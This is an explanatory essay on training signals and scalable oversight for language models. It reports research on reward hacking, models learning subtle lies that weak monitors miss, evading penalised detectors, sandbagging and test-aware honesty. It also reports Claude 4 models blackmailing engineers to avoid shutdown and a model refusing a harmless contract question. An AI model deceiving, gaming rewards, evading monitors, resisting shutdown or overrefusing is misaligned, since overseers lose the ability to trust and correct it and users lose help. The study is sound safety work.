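Suppose each of the 40 proposals is a contract that earns the company 1 point, and each of the 10 harmful contracts also costs outsiders 5 points. The 30 good contracts are worth 30 points in total and the harmful ones −40, so signing all 40 leaves everyone together 10 points worse off than signing none. But the company that signs them all earns 40 points, while its cautious rival earns none. The rule costs the cautious company money because the harm falls on outsiders, and better raters wouldn't change that. They would let it sign the 30 good contracts, but it would still earn 10 points less than its rival.

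Training on results can produce a tough competitor. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter buyer that learned from the outcomes of its deals. Against a simulated seller that begged for a better price, the buyer earned an average reward of 0.695, compared with 0.380 for GPT-5.4, the strongest closed model in the comparison. GPT-5.4 had no special training for this game, so the gap doesn't show how a buyer trained on people's ratings would have done. MONA's lower measured reward is closer to the disadvantage Cotra had in mind, though in one of its experiments the only reward lost was what the model could have gained by cheating.

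A negotiating model that wins more from each deal may also close fewer deals. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), models that learned to pursue points had conversations with people that lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for models that only imitated human negotiators. People became more likely to walk away with nothing instead of giving in. The simulated partner in training had given in more readily, so the models hadn't learned that stubbornness would lose them deals.

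Two such models can also do badly against each other. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single model to play both buyer and seller, it closed fewer deals than the untrained model. The two sides together lost up to 14% of the value available from trade when only one knew the other's price limit. So competition might make a developer feel forced to train on results, even though all developers would gain if none did.

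### What trains models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have moved towards training on results mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer against a known solution or run the code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces how this method, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, spread after the success of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It lets developers score huge numbers of attempts without a person reading any of them. A correct answer is also a much safer target than quarterly profit, since a model could raise profit by stealing, which wouldn't usually help it solve a maths problem.

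Yang and colleagues arrange training methods in five levels. At the first, people judge every attempt. At the second, developers turn human judgements into a reusable grader, such as a reward model. At the third, rewards no longer depend on people evaluating the work, and at the fourth, models begin to generate their own tasks. At the fifth, which is still an ideal, the model, its graders and its tasks all improve together. The higher levels save labour, but Yang and colleagues warn that errors become harder to notice if the model and its grader adapt to each other while independent tests show no progress.

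The main signals fail in different ways.

| Signal | Typical use | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Mathematics and code | The model passes the check without doing the task, or its work becomes unreadable |
| Outcome in an environment | Games and computer tasks | The measure leaves out harm along the way |
| Reward model trained on ratings | Conversation and conduct | It repeats raters' errors and misjudges unfamiliar situations |
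| AI judge | Writing and open-ended questions | The model learns what the judge overlooks |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | Questions without a known answer | A mistake earns reward if the model makes it consistently |

An automatic check can also encourage bluffing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so training rewards it for guessing instead of saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost 0.2 points, guessing would average $0.1 - 0.18 = -0.08$, and "I don't know" would score higher. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) proposes a way to predict, before training starts, whether an automatically checked reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, along with a training schedule that avoids this. The experiments used small models, and it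 is unknown whether the prediction holds for larger ones or for open-ended work.

People still set the goals, supply much of the data, choose the safety rules and audit the results. Their ratings matter most for conversation and good conduct, which no program can check directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary chat-based RLHF made up the vast majority of the data Anthropic used to train Claude 4's general conduct. The exact mix is hard to establish from outside. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce an Anthropic experiment without knowing the details of the company's training methods or tasks.

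### When lying pays and raters catch only some lies

Developers now combine these signals, so a question Cotra left open in 2021 has become practical. She asked what would happen if a result metric, such as money won in a negotiation game, rewarded lying and human evaluators couldn't consistently detect the lies.

Models trained only on results can learn to mislead. The 2017 negotiators feigned interest in items worthless to them so they could later "compromise" by giving them up. In the bargaining experiments, Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and left only the price offers to test how much the words mattered. The trained buyer's price advantage fell from 0.217 of the gap between the two price limits to 0.012, so most of it had come from what the buyer said. The trained seller kept its advantage without messages but closed only 2.5% of its deals, down from 63%.

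Suppose we add raters who catch some of the lies. A lie gains the model 2 points in the negotiation but loses it 10 if a rater notices. Raters notice 90% of crude lies and 5% of subtle ones. If the model starts with equal numbers of each, raters catch 47.5% of its lies, and the average lie loses 2.75 points. Training still deters only the crude lies, because a crude lie loses 7 points on average while a subtle one gains 1.5. As training removes the crude lies and encourages the subtle ones, the raters' catch rate falls to 5%, even though their ability hasn't changed.

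*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports this outcome in several experiments. The models could hack the reward, and a weak monitor could flag some of the hacks but never others. Whether it could flag a hack depended on a feature of the task or answer that the model could learn. Without a penalty, the models hacked at a high rate. When the researchers penalised flagged hacks, the models ended up with a high rate of hacks that the monitor couldn't flag.

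Evasion can also deprive the developer of most of the benefit of training. Wong and colleagues found that simply penalising a model whenever a monitor raised an alarm consistently led it to hack. With an AI judge as the monitor, the model was only slightly better at programming than before training, and far worse than a model trained without the opportunity to hack. With monitors that read the model's internal activity, it was slightly worse than before training.

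Cundy and Gleave's experiment shows most clearly when imperfect detection works. They imagined a company with two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer a lie if they don't recognise it, and expensive raters recognise lies but cost too much to use for everything. The company trains a lie detector on the expensive raters' verdicts on 5% of the data, then sends the expensive raters only the answers the detector flags.

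| Training method | Share of lies caught | Drift penalty | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | Default | 8% of answers were lies |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | Default | 93% were lies |
| Reinforcement learning | About 68% | Weak | About 90% were undetected lies |
| Reinforcement learning | About 68% | Strong | Lies fell towards zero |
| DPO on fixed answers | 82% | Default | 15% were lies |

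In this setting, moving from evasion to honesty required fairly few extra false alarms. A detector set to flag one truthful answer in 1,000 caught about 68% of lies, and one set to flag one in 100 caught about 91%. At the higher flagging rate, the strength of the drift penalty mattered much less, but a company would have to send about ten times as many truthful answers to the expensive raters.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the two training methods to exploration. In reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers of its own to each question and learns which score well. With DPO, it sees one fixed pair of answers per question, so it has little chance to discover which lies go undetected. It mostly learned how often the raters preferred lies overall. In another test, the researchers used a more powerful reward model, trained on the exact rewards, for reinforcement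 learning. This generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Predicting a flawed reward more accurately can therefore make the result worse, because the model gets a clearer signal about which lies go unpunished.

Cundy and Gleave recommend catching more than 90% of lies, preferring methods with little exploration, keeping the model close to an honest starting point, and reserving a separate monitor that isn't used in training. Staying close to that starting point may make cheating harder for a person to spot, however. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, models strongly penalized for drifting from their starting point more often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

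The experiment answers only part of Cotra's question. Its raters were simulated, and its models had at most 8 billion parameters and had already learned to be honest. It also had no separate measure of success, such as profit, so lies earned reward only by pleasing raters. Larger models may learn to lie from fewer missed lies, and developers increasingly use weak drift penalties when training models to reason. All of this suggests that developers could need a higher detection rate in practice.

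Penalties work well when the detector misses nothing. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could cheat only by editing certain files. A program compared the files before and after and caught every case, but few kinds of lying leave such a definite trace. With a penalty for tampering, the model's true performance recovered and kept improving. Filtering the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning also worked, and cheating stayed near zero throughout.

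Success with an imperfect detector can also depend on luck. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares ways of using a detector during training. The three runs of each method differed only in their random starting point. Using the detector's readings to shape the reward kept hacking low in all three runs. A direct penalty kept it low in only two, so a developer who tried it once could easily have concluded that it worked.

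A low rate of lying doesn't prove a model has learned to be honest, either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late version of a model from one reinforcement learning run. The researchers gave copies of each version different beliefs about what its grader rewarded, then tested whether it would break promises. The late version broke them only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far more often when it believed the opposite. The early version's behaviour depended much less on its beliefs. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

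This supports the part of Cotra's argument about a model that lies only when it expects to benefit. A developer who tests such a model for honesty may be measuring whether it has recognised the test.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* found no clear rise in lying when training favoured the company, which is evidence on the other side. It tested 18 models as customer service agents that knew a customer was owed something, such as a refund. Some rarely made false claims when they had only a business incentive to do so. But the paper also reports that training graded on deception made a model's lies more successful in conversations without that incentive, while the model lied about as often as before when the incentive was present, so counting lies would have missed the change.

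### When good conduct in chat doesn't carry over

Cheating on an automatic check might also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about possible hacks and trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training environments. Once it learned to hack the tasks, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Later training on human feedback improved its behaviour in chat, but not in tasks where it worked as an agent.

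Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the first part of this result with four open models. They built programming tasks vulnerable to three hacks. When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them under most settings. When the models knew of the hacks only from earlier training documents, two learned to use them.

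The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but its overall misalignment score was 12.8%. A comparison model that had no opportunity to hack also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. The largest model showed only a minimal increase after learning to hack from the prompts. So cheating on rewards can spread into other bad behaviour but doesn't always, and the reproduction didn't establish why.

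A model can behave well in chat and badly as an agent without having learned to cheat. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, since the chat-based RLHF included no examples of a model using tools as an agent. That training had been enough for models used mostly for chat. When Claude 4 had to act as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AI.

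Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the reward model from RLHF worked even less well. They think the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in this setting. If so, collecting more of its scores would have repeated the error.

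Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. A much smaller set of ordinary chats, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, did just as well. Feedback in chat can therefore carry over to agent work, at least when it teaches the model why an action is wrong. Adding tool descriptions to the existing chat exercises also helped, even though the model didn't need the tools.

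Training on scenarios similar to those in the test was riskier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

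## Ways to help raters judge harder work

Selecting examples by the reward model's scores did little good when its scores were wrong about how Claude should behave as an agent, so developers needed better judgements. Cotra had asked researchers to find ways of getting them in subjects where a model has more knowledge than its raters, "without resorting to training on outcome metrics". She was especially interested in non-experts judging expert work such as legal or medical advice.

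She suggested giving raters a helper model that points out flaws, splitting a judgement into smaller questions, training on judgements made after different amounts of thought, and filtering out ratings that are probably wrong. Researchers now use the term *scalable oversight* for methods like these, which should let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided.

### Helper models that point out flaws

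A helper model, or critic, reads the work and writes comments for the rater, who still makes the final judgment. It might point out a contradiction or look up a relevant fact online. This helps if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, as is usually the case with a bug in a program.

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, then showed the criticisms to raters who were looking for flaws (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Raters with this help found about 50% more flaws than raters without it. The criticisms also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but even they sometimes seemed to detect a bad answer without writing a criticism that explained what was wrong with it.

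OpenAI applied the idea to code in 2024 with CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues). Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in a review, which gave the researchers a reference description of every inserted bug. The researchers then trained the critic with RLHF. On code with naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and raters preferred its comments to theirs 63% of the time. OpenAI also reported that people reviewing code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

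CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust how many problems it raised, but catching more real bugs meant reporting more false ones. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the model under review improves. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic flags 16 of those but also 30% of the other 80. Of its 40 alarms, 16 are real. If only 2 programs in 100 contain a bug, the same critic raises about 31 alarms, and fewer than two of them are real on average. A rater who can test each alarm by running the code loses only time, but one who can't must either trust alarms that are nearly always false or ignore them.

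Raters' preferences helped train CriticGPT, so a convincing false alarm could earn reward just as a convincing wrong answer can. The inserted bugs guard against this, but only for the kinds of bug that contractors think of inserting. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had trained CriticGPT on fairly short answers and concentrated on errors that a reviewer can point to in one place. In Cotra's financial contracts, the harm comes from how the clauses interact, so a reviewer may not be able to point to it in one place.

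### Checkers that share the model's mistakes

A critic adds little if it misses the same flaws as the model it checks. This matters more when a second model replaces the rater, as AI judges often do when they supply rewards or monitor deployed systems.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures how much models' mistakes overlap. In this November study, 15 open models from five families judged claims from five datasets. The researchers counted cases of *false agreement*, in which two models accept the same false claim and a developer who relies on disagreement between them as a warning would get none.

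Suppose the two models have false positive rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

A developer can reduce this by choosing models that are more accurate or that make different mistakes. The table below uses average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one of their methods, 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The false positive rates are invented.

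| Pair of models | False positive rates | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different families | 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different families, second model less accurate | 20% and 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, both more accurate | 15% and 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Using a different company's model as the checker, as is often advised, helps only a little, and most of the gain disappears if that model is slightly less accurate. Measured false agreement was not consistently lower across model families than within them. It was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them by one method, but 8.4% within and 8.9% across by another. Individual pairs of models varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure a particular pair than to choose by family.

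Reading the models' internal activity helped somewhat. Two models' written answers both accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the internal activity. But the probes did better only because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models' written answers both accepted were false.

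Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without gold labels. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses the error when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are consistent. It therefore works worst on checkers trained to be consistent, which may be the ones a developer most wants to use.

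A detector trained to pick out false agreements did better on familiar material, with an AUROC of 0.82. That means it ranked a randomly chosen false agreement above a randomly chosen correct one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On datasets outside their training data, detectors scored only 0.64 to 0.66.

These were fixed claims with known answers, and errors may be even more correlated when one model judges text that another has written. Adding judges may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite research in which nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

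### Transluce's plan for an oversight model

Most AI judges are general-purpose models that developers ask to do the checking. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, plans to train a model specifically to oversee other models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) describes the plan. A user would ask, for example, whether a model is cheating on a task or trying to solve it. The oversight model would turn the question into a test, find data that meets the test's criterion, and let the user run the code to verify the result.

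One of Steinhardt's examples concerns *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. A short program generates coding tasks, gives each one to the model with and without a label marking it as a safety evaluation, and has another model rate the technical skill of the answers from 0 to 10. If the answers to the labeled tasks average more than 1.5 points lower, the program reports sandbagging. The oversight model has to predict which kinds of task will produce such a gap.

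Transluce would train the model on many such programs, including many based on experiments in published papers. The model would learn to predict some of a program's outputs from the others. Running the program gives the right answer, so Steinhardt argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'". Later stages would train the model to reason through harder cases and answer questions in ordinary language. The plan proceeds in steps so the team can tell early whether it is working, and Steinhardt expects details to change.

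If this worked, raters would have a helper that gives them tests instead of opinions. Running the program shows what it outputs, but someone still has to decide whether it tests the right thing. In the sandbagging example, the score comes from another AI judge, which might rate a worse answer higher. The test would also miss a model that recognises evaluations without the label, because that model would do equally badly with and without the label. A rater who doesn't know how models recognise tests might accept the program as a fair translation of the question.

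### Splitting a judgement into smaller questions

A developer could split the question of whether a contract is fair into narrower questions, such as who bears the loss if a price falls and whether the fees match the published schedule. Different raters could answer these questions, and someone would combine their answers. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed training models on tasks broken down this way.

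*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, applied a version of this to whole books. A model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, until one summary covered the book. A rater could judge each step by reading only the text it condensed, so training didn't require anyone to read the whole book. People who had read the books gave human-written summaries an average of about 6 out of 7. They gave the best model's summaries a 6 only 5% of the time and a 5 another 15% of the time. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and a rater who sees only one chapter can't know that a remark in it explains the ending.

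Splitting a check into narrower ones gave a mildly encouraging result in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026). The study used a benchmark of code from AI safety research, some of it subtly sabotaged. People do poorly at telling the sabotaged code from the rest. Debate between AI advisers gave an AI judge little or no help. Having many agents each investigate one narrowly defined kind of sabotage raised the AUROC by about 0.09 over a single judge, but the difference was within the noise. This approach also depends on someone listing the right kinds of sabotage to look for.

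Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting hard-to-supervise tasks into smaller ones will be enough, partly because the smaller tasks can still depend on judgements that people make badly. Searching a model for bad behaviour, for example, is a less well-defined job for agents than it looks, because someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, what a given response means and how to present the results. Those choices affect the larger judgement about whether the model is safe.

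The other problem is combining the answers. Five checks of a contract may all rely on the same valuation of the assets, just as the research papers shared an assumption, and whoever combines the answers has to judge how much they overlap. Bowkis and colleagues see no good solution to this in debate or in *recursive reward modelling*, in which people use AI assistants to help train more capable ones.

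Splitting a task into smaller questions can also hide the harm. If a 20-clause contract enables theft only through three clauses together, raters who look at one clause each can all answer correctly and still approve it. Asking about every set of three would take 1,140 questions, and few raters could say what most of the combinations meant.

### Giving raters more time

A rater who thinks for an hour may notice things they would miss in a minute, but training on hour-long judgements is expensive. In 1,000 hours, raters can produce 60,000 one-minute ratings or 200 five-hour ones. Cotra suggested collecting ratings after, say, one minute, ten minutes and one hour, training on all of them, and then testing whether the model also does well when judged by people who have thought for five hours.

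A reward model could estimate how raters would score an answer with more time if their judgements change in a predictable direction. Suppose a misleading answer gets 8 points after a minute, 6 after ten minutes and 3 after an hour, while a sound but difficult one gets 5, 6 and 7. A reward model given the time each rater took could learn that confident answers with vague sources tend to lose points over time. It might then give a low score to a new answer of that kind without anyone spending an hour on it.

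Time limits probably affect human raters' judgements, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had three minutes per question, often disagreed with people who had no time limit. But a developer who knows that slow judgements are better still doesn't know whether a model trained mainly on fast judgements will learn to match the slow ones.

The closest evidence comes from training models with weaker supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model. With a training term that let it keep its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks, so it hadn't simply copied its supervisor's mistakes. The results were much weaker on predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the case that matters most for RLHF.

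Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, distrusts this kind of generalisation. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it on poetry, it still avoided such remarks in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models wouldn't make this mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation might be improving, but said that Claude Fable had recently treated his question about a rental contract as a suspected cyberattack and refused to help.

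Irving traces this disagreement to conversations with Dario Amodei at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would still behave well when scaled up. Irving expects a shift when models pass human ability, and all of today's data comes from before that point.

For work that nobody can judge well, even a five-hour rating may not be a good enough test. Physicists had decades to think about the luminiferous aether, and many still wrongly believed it existed. Similarly, Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers who train a model on easier tasks would have to predict whether what it learns carries over to a hard task, since they can't measure performance on the hard task directly.

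### Filtering out unreliable ratings

Cotra's remaining suggestion was to check the ratings automatically, then discard those that are probably wrong or give more weight to those that are probably right. For independent raters choosing between two answers, statistics provides a natural weight. If a rater is right with probability $p$, their vote should count for

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who clicks at random gets 0. A rater who picks the worse answer 90% of the time gets −2.2, and is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time if the developer knows that this rater usually picks the worse answer.

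Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quoted a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes deliberately chose the worst response and at other times chose at random. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. If 90% of honest raters prefer answer A and 1% of all raters always choose B, A's share falls only from 90% to 89.1%.

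Raters who secretly use AI could do more damage. OpenAI relies on thousands of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. Cox spoke to three who worked on its projects, and two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that employed two of the three, said it removes anyone once it confirms they have used AI to complete a task. These accounts come from a few people, so we can't tell from them what share of the ratings came from AI.

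In Cox's account, people do most of the quality control. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and work finished suspiciously fast. An internal document tells them not to use AI detectors, because they "are not reliable", and not to tell raters why they are under suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Reviewers also can't use Grammarly, a writing assistant. These checks can catch a comment pasted from a chatbot, but a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and selects it would be much harder to spot.

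Suppose 30% of raters secretly ask the same chatbot, which wrongly picks answer B. The other 70% judge for themselves, and 60% of them correctly prefer answer A. A then gets only 42% of the votes, so the reward model learns the chatbot's mistake. Filtering out raters who often disagree with others would make this worse. A rater who copies the chatbot agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 58% of the time, compared with 48% for a rater who doesn't, so the copiers look more reliable. Gorbett and colleagues point out that methods that estimate error rates from agreement usually assume independent errors and fail when the errors are shared.

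Instead of relying on agreement between raters, a developer can mix in questions with gold labels and discard raters who do badly on them. This helps catch careless raters, and it works for subjects in which the developer already has the answers. But a rater's score on these questions is little evidence of how they do on contracts that nobody can judge. Discarding ratings from people who say they are unsure would also remove some of the most honest ratings.

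A company can, without contradiction, ban raters from using their own AI tools while developing critic models to help them. The developer knows which critic the raters used, can measure how often it raises false alarms, and can compare raters with and without it. If raters use AI secretly, the developer mistakes another model's opinion for an independent human judgement.

### Whether the help can keep up

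The main argument for optimism comes from Jan Leike, who worked on both of OpenAI's critic studies. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one, and reviewing a research paper takes far less time than writing it. If that holds for advanced AI, people with good assistants could supervise work they couldn't do themselves.

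In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth disputed the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. A clear counterexample from mathematics is that it is easy to write a program that stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Checking can also be hard in practical cases. A customer can compare two phones' screens in a shop but can't see a security flaw in either.

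Both positions can be right about different tasks. A critic can help show that work is bad by finding a single flaw, but showing that work is good means ruling out every serious flaw, including the ones that training has made hard to notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, applied this point to AI plans in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that people can't tell by inspecting an advanced system's output whether the consequences will be good.

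Yudkowsky and Irving debated the subject for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand higher to show stronger disagreement. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected *superalignment*, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution's work might help, and after that discussed scalable oversight in depth.

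Irving, who co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* with Bowkis, is optimistic even though he isn't confident in current methods. He told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies combine scalable oversight with training in good character and a lot of monitoring. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. None of the methods in use "definitely work at scale", he said, and he thinks AI development should already have slowed down. Resolution hopes to prove in simplified mathematical settings which methods fail and which succeed, then test them in small experiments.

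One obstacle he described is the *obfuscated argument*. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. She fixed one weakness in the rules after another until she reached one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point it out.

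Irving thinks the same could happen with any method that relies on a model to explain why something is true or false. If the model is better at finding evidence for a claim than evidence against it, the wrong side can win even though nobody has hidden anything. A more capable critic would find more errors, but the model it criticises could also produce more complicated arguments. Irving said there is no good solution yet. Current experiments may not reveal the problem, because models' accuracy falls after a couple of rounds of argument, whereas people can debate for hours.

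Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human preferences and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's (2026) summary in the November interview *Paul Christiano*. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution as they become more capable. People would then have to decide whether to trust that solution, and Bowkis and colleagues expect them to judge such research badly.
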